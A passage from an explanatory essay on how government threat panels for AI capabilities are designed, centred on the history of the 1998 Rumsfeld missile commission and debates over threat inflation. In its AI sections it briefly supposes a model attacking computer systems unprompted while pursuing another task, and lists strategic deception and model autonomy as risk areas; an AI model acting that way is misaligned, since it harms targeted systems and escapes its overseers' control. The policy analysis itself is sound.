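# Expert panels that assess threats from AI capabilities: how to design them so they neither overstate nor understate

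## What a threat panel does and what counts as getting a threat wrong

A threat panel is a group of experts appointed by a government, legislature or international body to estimate a danger. It gathers evidence, debates it, and reports how large, how likely and how near the danger is, but it does not run programmes to counter it. Such panels have assessed Soviet forces, ballistic missiles and electromagnetic pulse attacks, and several now assess artificial intelligence.

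Threat panels come in four common forms. A temporary commission, such as the one that examined the ballistic missile threat to the United States in 1998, reports once and dissolves. A standing advisory board reports repeatedly to a department or a legislature, and either has no fixed end date or has terms that its sponsor can renew. An international scientific panel, such as the one that wrote the International AI Safety Report, draws researchers from many countries to review the published evidence. A panel attached to a regulator advises the office that enforces the rules. The European Union's scientific panel on AI, for example, can send that office a formal warning.

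*Congressional Commissions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts 174 temporary commissions that the US Congress created between 1989 and 2025. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) counts 1,021 committees that advised the executive branch in fiscal year 2023. Many of these bodies have nothing to do with threats (one advises on the Gettysburg battlefield park), but the same rules and habits shape the ones that do.

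### Why governments appoint outsiders

American intelligence agencies already write National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgments on questions such as when a rival state will have a new weapon. The Commerce Department has also set up an office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the risks of AI systems. A government, or a legislature that distrusts it, brings in outside experts when it doubts the answers it gets or suspects that nobody is answering its question.

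The older reason is doubt about the answers. Analysts who wrote an estimate have a record to defend and will tend to read new evidence in light of what they have already said. With AI, the gap in the question matters at least as much. A capability evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do, might show that a model can break into a practice computer network. It would not show who would want to use that ability, against whom, or whether real networks would withstand the attack. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), an opinion article by a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, identifies another limit, which is that the centre's parent agency builds consensus standards and does not regulate. Baird wants a commission to say what capacity for evaluating AI the government needs and how fast it could build it.

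Legislators also create panels for political reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, a commission can bring in expertise that legislators lack, take up a subject that falls between several committees, and get attention for its findings because both parties chose its members. Critics cited in the same survey say legislators also use commissions to take credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it, and to have someone to blame if the result is unpopular. Congress does not have to respond to a commission's findings, so a panel can estimate a danger correctly and still have no effect.

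DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a provision in the annual US defence bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon officials. According to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the committee's duties include assessing adversaries' progress in advanced AI and developing strategies for the department to adopt the technology. The people who estimate the danger would therefore also help run the department's response to it. They may know more than any outsider, but they cannot provide an independent check on the department's view.

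### The founding mandate

A panel's mandate is usually a statute, an executive order or a charter. Seven parts of the mandate affect the panel's estimate: the question, the appointing authority, the members' terms, the staff, access to secrets, the deadline, and the arrangement for public and secret versions of the report.

The question a panel is given shapes its work more than anything else. Baird proposes four questions for her commission, on the federal government's role and capabilities, the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, the sharing of information, and alliances abroad. All four concern what to do. She treats the need for action as settled because the heads of the AI companies are sounding the alarm, so a commission with her mandate would start from an existing estimate of the threat and would not have to make its own. A proposed amendment on AI and defence, which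 the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025, comes closer to a threat panel's question. It lists areas where advanced AI may endanger national security, among them chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, cyber capabilities, model autonomy, strategic deception, and the use of AI to produce more powerful AI. The list ends with "other areas", which is prudent because experts with a deadline will spend most of their time on the items listed by name.

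Party leaders in Congress commonly choose the members of temporary commissions, either jointly or separately, and some statutes let the president fill seats or reserve seats for serving legislators. Members of standing committees often serve two-year terms, which sponsors may stagger so that some experienced members always remain. According to the Congressional Research Service, staff sizes range from none to the 80 full-time employees of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. A panel without staff depends on whoever briefs it, often the agency whose estimate it is supposed to review.

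*Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022) found that Congress usually lets its commissions hold hearings and obtain information from federal agencies, but only occasionally lets them issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The 11 September commission, which had subpoena power, read more than 2.5 million pages and interviewed over 1,200 people. A right to agency files is less useful for assessing AI, because much of the relevant evidence is held by private companies.

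Deadlines vary just as widely, from under six months for a commission on college costs to three years or more for one on antitrust law. Baird asks for an initial report in six months. She cites as precedent a task force of the Markle Foundation, which she once headed. In 2002, the task force drew up a plan for sharing intelligence in about six months. But it was designing a reform, and estimating a disputed danger from scattered evidence may well take longer.

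A panel that works with secret information will often write two reports, one classified and one public. Readers of the public report see the conclusions but only part of the evidence, so they have to trust that the rest supports those conclusions.

### Open meetings and the exemptions from them

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after a House committee found that advisory bodies had multiplied without any common policy for them. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that the act generally covers a committee that the president or an agency establishes or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The committee must file a charter stating its mission and duties. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It must publish notice of each meeting at least 15 days ahead, open the meeting to the public, keep detailed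 minutes and deposit any report with the Library of Congress. If the president set up the committee, he must also tell Congress how he proposes to act on its public recommendations, or why he proposes not to.

A panel on missiles or AI-enabled weapons could hardly do its work under those rules without some relief. It would have to discuss intelligence sources in front of an audience. Even where nothing is secret, Straus and Wolanin note that public scrutiny may restrict what commissioners ask and how witnesses answer. The law gives relief in three ways:

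- The act that founds a panel can exempt it from the whole law or from particular provisions.
- The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* chapter exempts any committee of the Central Intelligence Agency outright, and one serving the Director of National Intelligence if the Director finds that national security rules out compliance.
- A committee under the law can close a single meeting on set grounds, which include the protection of trade secrets.

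The Pentagon's steering committee needs no exemption, because the law does not reach bodies that consist entirely of federal officials.

A full exemption from the law removes the duty to have a balanced membership along with the duty to hold open meetings, but secrecy doesn't require a one-sided panel. Congress could instead waive only the open-meeting rule. A panel can also close just the sessions where AI companies discuss confidential test results and leave the rest of the law in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* suggests that closing meetings is already routine. It puts the total for fiscal year 2014 at 7,173 meetings of 825 committees.

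### Capability, intent, vulnerability and threat

Much disagreement about threats comes from people using the same word while estimating different things. Capability is what an adversary or an AI system can do, regardless of intent. Intent is what an actor wants to do. Vulnerability is a weakness in the target that would let the capability cause harm. A threat combines a capability, a vulnerable target, and either an actor that could use the capability or an AI system's own tendency to use it.

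A panel that only counts long-range missiles has measured capability but has not yet estimated the threat, which also depends on intent and vulnerability. A missile's capability consists of its range, payload and reliability. Britain has submarine missiles that could reach American cities, but no panel in Washington worries about them because nobody supposes that Britain means to fire them. A hostile government with the same missile may have that intent. Whether the target is vulnerable depends on whether the United States could intercept the missile or destroy it before launch.

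Threats from AI have the same parts, but they are harder to separate. Suppose a model can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. A test can measure this capability. The actor might be a criminal gang that wants ransom money, and the vulnerability might be a hospital's outdated systems. But the model might also attack a system without being told to, while pursuing some other task. In that case no human intends harm, and the panel has to estimate the model's own tendency to do this and the quality of the controls around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security, describes the line between threat and vulnerability as blurring here, because weak oversight of a powerful AI system could turn the system itself into the threat.

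The same report uses a formula common in national security work, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. It uses "threat" more narrowly, for actors, intentions and capabilities, and counts vulnerability separately. Multiplying makes sense because a capable enemy poses little risk to an invulnerable target. But the formula also makes it tempting to estimate the three numbers separately, as if one did not affect another. Attackers adapt, so if hospitals harden their systems, the gang may turn to schools. A panel that lowered the vulnerability figure but left the threat figure unchanged would then understate the danger to schools. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists treats the formula as a heuristic.

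### Overstatement and understatement

A panel overstates a threat when it gives the danger a higher probability, a greater size or an earlier date than the evidence available at the time supported. It understates a threat when it errs in the other direction on any of these. One report can do both, for example by predicting a rival's first long-range missile five years too early and underestimating how many would follow.

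The phrase "available at the time" excludes hindsight, so a reviewer has to reconstruct the evidence as it stood on the day of the report and leave out whatever defectors, archives or tests later revealed. Some of that evidence may have been available to an AI company but not to the panel. If the panel never asked for the company's test results, it is partly to blame for not having them. If it asked but had no power to insist, its reasoning may have been sound and the fault lies in its mandate.

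Even when a panel has evidence about AI, it can be hard to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a jump on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, may not carry over to reliable performance in the field, so a panel that treats every jump as a usable weapon will overstate the threat. The Federation also warns that a failed deployment does not show that the underlying progress is unreal. A panel will understate the threat if it takes every failed product as proof that the technology cannot advance.

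A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a panel gave the right probability. Suppose one panel gives a missile test within five years a 20% chance and another gives it 2%. If the test takes place, the result clearly favours the first panel, which had given it ten times the probability. It does not show that 20% was exactly right, nor does it refute 20%, since events with that probability should happen about one time in five. If no test takes place, the first panel had given that outcome 80% and the second 98%. The ratio is only about 1.2, so the result should barely move anyone who was undecided between them.

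Even several years without the predicted events are poor evidence that panels overstated the threat. If panels issue ten independent warnings, each correctly putting the probability at 20%, there is about an 11% chance that none of the ten events occurs (0.8^10). Judging a panel's calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, requires many numerical forecasts. A temporary commission makes only a few, and if it writes "could" or "may" instead of giving numbers, its calibration can't be measured.

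A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Vaccination sharply cut the danger from polio without eliminating the virus, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Judging by the number of cases, someone who predicted in 1950 that epidemics would continue for decades would look like an alarmist today, but that prediction described a world without the vaccine. Similarly, a panel could look alarmist if it warned that AI models would soon be able to attack hospital software and hospitals then fixed the software in time.

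When a predicted harm doesn't happen, the panel can always claim that its warning prevented it. That claim is credible only if there is evidence that somebody took precautions before the harm was expected, and that those precautions blocked the route to harm the panel had described. If hospitals that ignored a warning were attacked and hospitals that acted on it were not, the warning was probably sound. If neither group was attacked, the warning looks more like an overstatement. Panels can make their warnings easier to check by estimating how probable the harm is if nothing changes and how probable it is if the government acts.

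### The estimate and the decision

A government can act against a danger it thinks improbable without anyone overstating it. A panel might put the chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack at 5%, and a minister might spend heavily on defences because the harm would be enormous. If no attack comes, that doesn't show that either of them was wrong. The decision depends on the estimate and on how severe the harm would be, what the precaution costs, and whether there will be time to act later. The Federation of American Scientists says that early action on AI may lock in weak or misdirected measures, while delay may leave societies exposed to risks that are hard to reverse once the systems have spread.

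Mixing the two steps also distorts the estimates. Panel members who believe that an estimate of 5% will not persuade anybody to act may be tempted to write 20%. The minister, unaware of this, then adds a safety margin to a figure that already contains one. Officials who dread the cost of a programme have the opposite temptation, to report too low a figure. In either case, nobody who uses the figure later can recover the original estimate, and the next panel starts from a distorted record.

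There are three main views on what panels are good for. Some argue that outside panels correct official estimates, which tend to understate threats because agencies wait for proof. Others hold that outside panels tend to overstate threats, because the people who appoint them often want an alarming answer and choose members who will give it. Advocates of broad scientific panels think that a large and varied group that must agree on a text and show its evidence will err less in either direction.

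## The case that official estimates understate threats and outside panels correct them

Governments usually hear about new dangers first from their own intelligence agencies, which some critics think are too cautious to warn in time. An analyst who reports a weapon that doesn't exist makes a mistake everyone can see, so agencies prefer to wait for direct evidence, such as a photograph of a test stand or a missile in flight. A government that builds weapons in secret will hide that evidence. Analysts then fill the gap with assumptions, and American analysts easily assume that a rival will develop a missile as the United States did, slowly and with many tests. Once they have published an estimate, they have a reason to defend it. Each of these habits leads analysts to predict a later date for the weapon.

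Outsiders have no earlier estimate to defend. If they are cleared to read everything the analysts have read, they can tell which conclusions rest on evidence and which on assumptions, and ask how much the estimated date of the threat would change if an assumption were wrong.

The main case for this view is the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which reported in July 1998 and is usually called the Rumsfeld Commission after its chairman, the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Its members wrote that where intelligence agencies had judged important missile programmes narrowly by what they knew, their assessments ran two to eight years behind the programmes and missed some completely. If a missile takes five years to develop, an estimate that runs two years late leaves three years' warning, and one that runs five years late leaves none.

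That figure describes programmes the agencies were slow to notice. The commission's public summary doesn't count programmes that the agencies expected but that never appeared, so it can't show that they err more often in one direction. American intelligence agencies made both errors about Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear programme much larger than the agencies had reported, and in 2002 the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

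### The 1995 estimate

The dispute that produced the commission began with the CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of November 1995, *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years*. The agencies considered 18 countries and left out the declared nuclear powers, Russia, China, France and Britain. They judged that no other country would develop or acquire a ballistic missile in the next 15 years that could threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. Republicans in Congress wanted to build a national missile defence soon, but the Clinton administration did not. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing a year later, the chairman, Arlen Specter, said that some in the administration had used the estimate as a basis for deferring a national missile defence.

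The limit to 48 states left out a possible threat to Alaska and Hawaii. North Korea was working on a two-stage missile, the Taepo Dong 2, with an estimated range of 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres. At the upper end, it could reach parts of Alaska and the far western islands of Hawaii. Some analysts thought it could be operational by 2000, and others thought 2005 was the earliest possible date. Someone who read only the headline judgment would not have learned that some analysts thought a North Korean missile might be able to reach American soil within five years.

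Several assumptions supported the 15-year judgment. The agencies expected to detect any home-grown programme for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, many years before deployment. They expected an export-control agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, to keep limiting the trade in missiles and parts, and they expected no country that had ICBMs to sell them. They considered foreign assistance a "wild card" that could sometimes speed up a programme. They thought Iran's technology and economy were too weak to produce an ICBM in less than 15 years, and that Iraq would need at least 15 years even with substantial foreign help.

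The body of the estimate was less certain than its headline. If North Korea pursued a more aggressive programme than the analysts thought likely and progressed faster than they thought possible, it might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres as early as 2010. At the top of that range, the missile could reach the western United States. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, likewise found that the agencies had stated their main judgment with complete certainty, which their own caveats and gaps in intelligence did not support.

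### The Gates review

Congress ordered two outside reviews in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997. The Arms Control Association reported that several members suspected the administration had influenced the estimate to justify its policy. For the first review, John Deutch, the Director of Central Intelligence, appointed a panel led by Robert Gates, a former director. Its members included the physicist Sidney Drell and Henry Rowen, a former chairman of the council that produces National Intelligence Estimates.

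The panel's unanimous report, published as the CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), rejected the charge of political influence but called the estimate "politically naive" and the failure to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully "foolish from every possible perspective". It also found that managers had supervised too little and analysts had drafted in haste. Its main analytical criticism was that the agencies had said too little about why governments wanted missiles. A government that wants to terrorise a city needs much less accuracy than one that wants to hit a military base, so its engineers can skip difficult work.

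The panel also noticed that the agencies treated motive inconsistently. They had set it aside for ICBMs because they thought the technology was out of reach. For ship-launched cruise missiles, they accepted that the technology was within reach but dismissed the danger because they saw no motive. Gates and his colleagues recommended a permanent "red team" of inventive engineers to look for unexpected routes to a missile threat.

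Even so, they agreed with the estimate that the United States was unlikely to face an ICBM developed and tested by a Third World country before 2010, even if that country bought foreign parts and help. They thought the technical case for this was stronger than the estimate had presented. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a space launcher. A country that bought the parts would still have to make them work together and test the missile before trusting it with a nuclear warhead.

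This result counts against the explanation that the agencies chose their date to defend an earlier estimate. The Gates panel had no earlier estimate to defend, and it reached the same conclusion after studying the documents behind this one. Gates and Rowen's background as former intelligence officials does not easily explain the agreement either, because James Woolsey, like Gates a former Director of Central Intelligence, sat on the Rumsfeld Commission, which reached a very different conclusion.

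### The commission's mandate, members and access

The second review had a broader task than the Gates panel, which had to examine an existing estimate. By statute, the commission had to assess "the nature and magnitude" of the missile threat for itself, and it had six months from its first meeting to do so. The statute also provided that the defence secretary and the Director of Central Intelligence should cooperate fully and promptly. According to the charter in the commission's *Executive Summary* (1998), Congress did not ask for recommendations on how to respond to the threat.

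The Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and the minority leaders of both chambers nominated the nine members, and the Director of Central Intelligence formally appointed them. Greg Thielmann, who had retired from the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in *Rumsfeld Reprise* (2003) that the Republican majority named six of the nine, breaking with the custom of dividing seats in proportion. The members held differing views on defence policy. They included Paul Wolfowitz, a strong supporter of missile defence, Barry Blechman, a former arms control official under President Carter, and the physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing critic of missile defences.

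The commissioners had unusually good access to information. In *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, a talk given with two other commissioners at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Rumsfeld (1999) described some 200 briefings by more than 300 people. The members asked for three briefings on some subjects, sometimes because the first had left out information they should have had. They could see the most closely held intelligence programmes. They also took advice from teams of engineers at rocket manufacturers, who knew which steps in building a missile were hard and which a hurried programme could skip.

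Whenever their views diverged, the members asked for more briefings, and in the end all nine signed the same findings. Rumsfeld said he wanted unanimity because readers could easily have dismissed a divided panel whose evidence they couldn't check. The full report ran to more than 300 secret pages, and the public saw about 36. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect a wish to be believed. It is still meaningful, because the members disagreed about how to respond to missiles both when they began and when they finished.

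### The assumptions the commission changed

The commissioners traced their disagreement with the agencies mainly to three assumptions.

- **Foreign help.** The agencies had treated it as a wild card. The commissioners thought it was the normal way to build missiles. Russia and China supplied Iran, North Korea sold missiles and production know-how to Iran and Pakistan, and the newer missile states had begun to help each other.
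- **Standards of testing and reliability.** The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted large numbers of accurate, safe and reliable missiles. A government that wanted a few missiles to frighten Washington could accept much worse ones and finish sooner. The agencies had expected a regular series of tests before any deployment, yet North Korea had deployed its medium-range No Dong after what analysts believed was a single successful flight.
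- **Concealment.** The commissioners assumed that a government would hide its programme and had learned how American intelligence watched it. The agencies' failure to see an activity was therefore weak evidence that it wasn't happening.

The commissioners also worked backward from the first flight of a long-range missile, asking what work remained and by what routes a country might complete it, whereas analysts normally project forward from what a programme has demonstrated. They looked at inputs, such as foreign technology, the speed of construction and the money a poor country was willing to spend, because these can appear years before a test. They acknowledged that this method meant extrapolating beyond what the hard evidence clearly supported.

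With these changes, the commissioners concluded that North Korea and Iran would be able to "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the capability. They estimated ten years for Iraq, where UN sanctions and inspections had set back the missile industry. The US government might not know about the decision for several of those years. The commissioners described the threat as broader, more mature and faster-moving than the agencies had reported, and said the agencies were losing their ability to give warning. They added that some routes, such as launching a short-range missile from a ship or buying a complete long-range missile, might leave little or no warning.

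In their headline, the commissioners went further than their analysis by treating a missile's first flight as an ability to inflict major destruction. In the body of the summary, they wrote that a country with a well-developed industry based on the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile, could achieve the *first flight* of a long-range missile within about five years. They wrote that Iran could "demonstrate" one. A missile that has flown once may still lack a warhead that can survive re-entry, and it may never work again.

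### From the August 1998 launch to 2017

Events soon seemed to support the commission's warnings. It had said that Iran might test its medium-range Shahab-3 at any time, and Iran tested it about a week after the report came out. On 24 August the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Hugh Shelton, wrote to a senator that the Chiefs thought it unlikely that a country could quickly build an ICBM with foreign help without being detected. A week later, North Korea launched a three-stage Taepo Dong 1 to try to put a satellite in orbit.

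The agencies already knew about the missile. Their 1995 estimate described it as having two stages, and one group of analysts thought it could fly at any time. But the agencies did not know about the third stage until the launch, as they admitted in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*. The launch was therefore good evidence for the commission's point about concealment, but weaker evidence about the date, because the satellite failed to reach orbit and North Korea had not shown that it could bring a warhead back through the atmosphere.

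After the launch, the CIA partly accepted the commission's view. *Missile Controversies* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1999) collected the public replies, including a September speech by Robert Walpole, the CIA's missile specialist. He was in "basic agreement" with the commission on North Korea. He disagreed on Iran because the Shahab-3 had come several years after the North Korean missile it was based on, even with foreign help, and at that pace Iran would need many more years to build an ICBM. He said the agencies could give five years' warning of an ICBM unless a country bought one, bought the factory or converted a space launcher, which might take as little as two years.

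In 1998 a minority of senators blocked a bill to make deploying missile defences national policy. The following year Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act, which President Clinton signed in July 1999. It committed the United States to deploy a defence against limited missile attack as soon as technologically possible.

North Korea announced a pause in long-range tests in September 1999. It first flew the Taepo Dong 2 in July 2006, and the missile failed within a minute. Related rockets failed to put satellites in orbit in 2009 and April 2012 before one succeeded that December. North Korea's first ICBM test came on 4 July 2017, almost 19 years after the commission reported. That November it tested a larger missile whose estimated range covered the whole continental United States.

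Iran put its first satellite into orbit in 2009 but had not tested an ICBM by 2025. In February 1999, Blechman announced that the commissioners had added Iraq to the five-year group because UN inspections were breaking down. In February 2003, UN inspectors who had returned to Iraq found that one of its missiles exceeded the UN's 150-kilometre range limit, and they began to supervise its destruction. The United States invaded in March. American-led inspectors later found plans for longer-range missiles, but no ICBM programme.

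### Scoring the findings

The commission's most famous finding is hard to score because it is conditional. Whether a country has an ICBM in five years depends on whether it has decided to build one and how fast it can work. If there is a 50% chance that a country has already decided, and an 80% chance that it succeeds within five years of deciding, the chance of a missile within five years is 40%. If the chance that it has decided is only 10%, the chance of a missile falls to 8%. The commissioners estimated the speed but not the probability of a decision, so their finding is consistent with both cases.

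It also means that the passage of time is weak evidence about whether the estimate of speed was right. In the first example, someone who saw no missile after five years would mostly conclude that the country had never decided to build one. The probability that it had decided would drop from 50% to about 17%, but the belief that it could have built one in five years would hardly need to change.

| The commission's finding in 1998 | What happened | Score |
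|---|---|---|
| North Korea *could* have an ICBM about five years after a decision | First ICBM test in 2017; date of the decision unknown | Probably too fast for the Scud-based route |
| Iran *could* have one about five years after a decision | No ICBM test by 2025 | Untested if Iran never decided; wrong if it had decided by 1998 |
| Iraq *could* have one within ten years once UN controls ended | The 2003 invasion removed the government | Untested |
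| North Korea and Iran were already pursuing a direct threat to US territory | North Korea built one much later; Iran had not by 2025 | Right about North Korea's aim, doubtful about Iran's |
| Foreign help was normal | The Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri both derived from the No Dong | Right |
| Governments could hide important parts of a programme | The third stage of the Taepo Dong 1 surprised the agencies | Right about parts of a programme |
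| Sale of a complete ICBM, foreign basing or launch from a ship might give almost no warning | No such threat to the United States is known to have appeared | Possible, but no sign of it so far |

North Korea is the best test of the five-year figure. It was already developing the Taepo Dong 2 in 1995, so by the commission's estimate the missile should have flown by about 2000. It is fair to exclude the pause in testing, a diplomatic choice that covered most of the years between 1999 and 2006. But the missile failed when it flew, and so did the next two satellite launches with related rockets. Building an ICBM from Scud technology was evidently harder than the commissioners believed.

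The 2017 missile used a more powerful engine than the Scud-derived ones. Some outside analysts traced the engine to a Soviet design, which would support the commission's emphasis on foreign help, although they still dispute how North Korea obtained it. If North Korea committed to that design only in the early 2010s, it may have needed about five years after all.

The 1995 estimate's main judgment came true. By November 2010, when the 15 years it covered ended, no country outside the declared nuclear powers had a missile that could threaten the contiguous states. That doesn't justify the certainty with which the agencies stated the judgment. Analysts had disagreed about whether the Taepo Dong 2 could be ready by 2000 or would be operational no earlier than 2005. Its failed first flight in 2006 fitted the second view much better.

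The commission was therefore more accurate about the assumptions than about the dates. It was right that countries shared technology, skipped tests and hid their work, but the agencies were right that an ICBM was still a long way off, because the engineering remained difficult however much help a country received. Gates and his colleagues had already made both points in 1996, when they criticised the agencies' reasoning but upheld their conclusion.

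### How critics and defenders read the record

Thielmann wrote on the report's fifth anniversary, when no emerging missile state had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. He argued that the commissioners had been wrong about the countries' intentions, their speed, or both. He granted that the five-year period formally began only when a country decided to build an ICBM. But the commissioners had also written that North Korea and Iran placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were "even now" pursuing the means, which suggested that the period had already begun for both countries.

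Rumsfeld gave him some support by dropping the condition himself. He told the Senate in September 1998 that these countries "ARE acquiring an ICBM capability" and that North Korea might have made its decision four years earlier, which meant a missile might have been a year away. Blechman was more careful in 1999, when he told the Heritage audience that the commission was "not talking about a threat five years from now".

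Thielmann also thought that the report blurred the differences between payloads. A nuclear warhead is heavy and needs a powerful missile, while a chemical or biological one is lighter but hard to deliver by ICBM. After the 1998 launch, supporters of missile defence suggested that the Taepo Dong 1 could carry a small chemical or biological warhead to the United States, which critics mocked as the "golf ball of death". Thielmann's objection is strong because a threat estimate has to cover the harm a weapon could do as well as its range. But in 2003 it was too early for him to say that time had proved the predictions "dead wrong". The predictions were conditional, so five quiet years could not refute them, and North Korea did eventually build the missile.

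The commission's defenders think it asked a better question than the agencies had. *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* (Spring, 1998) suggested that the Clinton administration had put a "loaded question" to the agencies to get a reassuring answer. The Gates panel's account of the drafting counts against this. The Pentagon's missile defence office had asked about the foreign missile threat to the whole United States, and the military's Space Command had wanted the threat to allies and forces abroad covered too. The scope narrowed while the agencies were writing. Inattention by the agencies' managers seems a better explanation than a plot, but the answer was too narrow either way.

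Spencer (1999), in *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, made a better argument for the commission: the No Dong test had in effect also tested the Iranian and Pakistani missiles based on it, so analysts who waited for each country to complete its own series of tests would wait too long. That was true of medium-range missiles, because there was a proven design to copy, but no seller had offered Iran or North Korea a proven ICBM. Spencer, like others at Heritage, treated success with shorter-range missiles as evidence that longer-range ones would soon follow.

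The Heritage talk contains another argument for the commission, which Rumsfeld attributed to Wolfowitz. If a government keeps the same goal for years and can keep buying technology and hiring technicians, it will eventually reach that goal. North Korea fits that description well, but it took 19 years, and a government with 19 years to prepare has different options from one with five.

Garwin accepted the findings but rejected the main use politicians made of them. Soon after the report appeared, he publicly objected to people treating it as support for a national missile defence. He argued that a hostile country could more easily launch a short-range missile from a ship near the coast, which the planned defence could not stop. The commission's summary supports his point about ships, since it listed launch from the sea as a way to threaten American territory sooner than with an ICBM.

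### The same argument about AI

Governments have been late to assess AI. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT was released. Many experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2021, forecasters recruited for a project by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it solved about 50%. Supporters of an outside panel can therefore argue that officials who wait for proof of a danger will again be years behind.

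Each assumption that the Rumsfeld Commission changed has a counterpart in AI. A criminal group that could never train a frontier model could still download or steal one, so an analyst who judges the group only by its ability to train models might wrongly consider it harmless. The group also may not need the near-perfect reliability that a company wants in an AI system it sells. If each attack on a computer network independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Companies can also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a panel that tests only public models may be estimating last year's capability.

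An AI panel could also track inputs, as the commission did. Orders for chips, new data centres and contracts for electricity show that a company is preparing to train a larger model before there is a model to test. But inputs measure effort, and the commission's experience with North Korea shows that effort can predict very poorly when a capability will arrive. A panel would need evidence that more computing power has reliably produced the particular ability it is worried about.

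AI models can be more capable than officials expected without posing a greater threat than officials estimated. A model may improve faster than anyone expected at finding software flaws while defenders use the same model to repair them. A panel could also make a conditional finding like the commission's, such as that a group could attack hospitals with AI within six months of deciding to. For that finding to be useful, the panel would have to estimate how many groups are likely to decide to attack and how many hospitals would still be vulnerable.

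Outside panels on AI also have less of an official estimate to correct. The Rumsfeld Commission could test a detailed judgment by the intelligence agencies, and the agencies could respond to the commission in public. Governments have published few comparable estimates for AI, and much of the inside knowledge belongs to companies whose leaders often warn about the dangers themselves. An outside panel may have to produce the first full estimate, and nobody can assume that the existing opinions it draws on understate the threat.

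## The case that outside panels overstate threats

People who commission an outside threat panel usually suspect that the official estimate is too low. Critics of these panels think this suspicion largely determines the result, even when no one lies. They argue that the sponsor chooses members who share the suspicion, and that these members interpret thin evidence in light of it and lose little if the danger never arrives.

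Political scientists call this kind of overstatement threat inflation. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a 2009 book on the subject, define it as attempts by elites to create more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. The book is mostly about presidents and the invasion of Iraq, but much of its reasoning applies to panels. It is hard to know what a disinterested analyst would have concluded, and a critic who dislikes a policy can call any warning inflated, so the charge needs support from the evidence available when the panel wrote.

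### How honest experts can produce an alarming report

Some people who ask for a second opinion on a threat benefit if the threat looks larger. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that small groups with much to gain from an aggressive policy often prevail over the many people who each bear a little of its cost. For example, an air force that wants bombers has good reason to promote a frightening estimate, while a taxpayer has little reason to spend a year disputing it.

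The choice of members can raise the estimate even if every member is honest. Suppose ten specialists put the probability of an attack at 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30 and 40%. Their average is 16.5%. A sponsor who appoints the three most worried gets a panel with an average of 30%. If those three sign a unanimous report, readers may conclude from their agreement that the evidence is strong.

Panel members also have to interpret ambiguous evidence. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information into what they already believe, and that they see other governments as more united and better organised than they are. Fitting evidence to existing beliefs affects optimists as much as pessimists, but overestimating a government's unity tends to increase alarm, because a factory that overproduces or a general who protects his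 budget looks like part of a plan.

Finally, a missed attack would damage a panel member's reputation far more than a false alarm. If the damage were 19 times as great, a member who cared only about reputation would warn whenever the probability of attack exceeded 5%. That might be enough to justify warning a government, but the panel overstates the threat if its members write as though the attack were likely.

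Panel members have often taken new posts before anyone can check their forecasts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who led a disputed panel in 1976, joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981, three years before the date of one of that panel's forecasts. According to Militarist Monitor's critical profile, *Rumsfeld Missile Commission*, Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz took the two top posts at the Pentagon before the commission's five-year forecast period had ended.

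Official analysts, like outside panelists, fear blame for a missed attack, so that fear can't explain why the panelists would be more alarmist. The case that outside panels overstate threats depends mainly on who chooses their members and how.

### The Gaither Committee

In 1957, while the Eisenhower administration was considering a costly national programme of fallout shelters, the president's science advisers set up a panel of outsiders to study how to protect the population. It was known as the Gaither Committee after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, who also chaired the board of RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. More than ninety people took part. The historian David Snead, in *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report*, described the committee's members as leading scientific, business and military experts.

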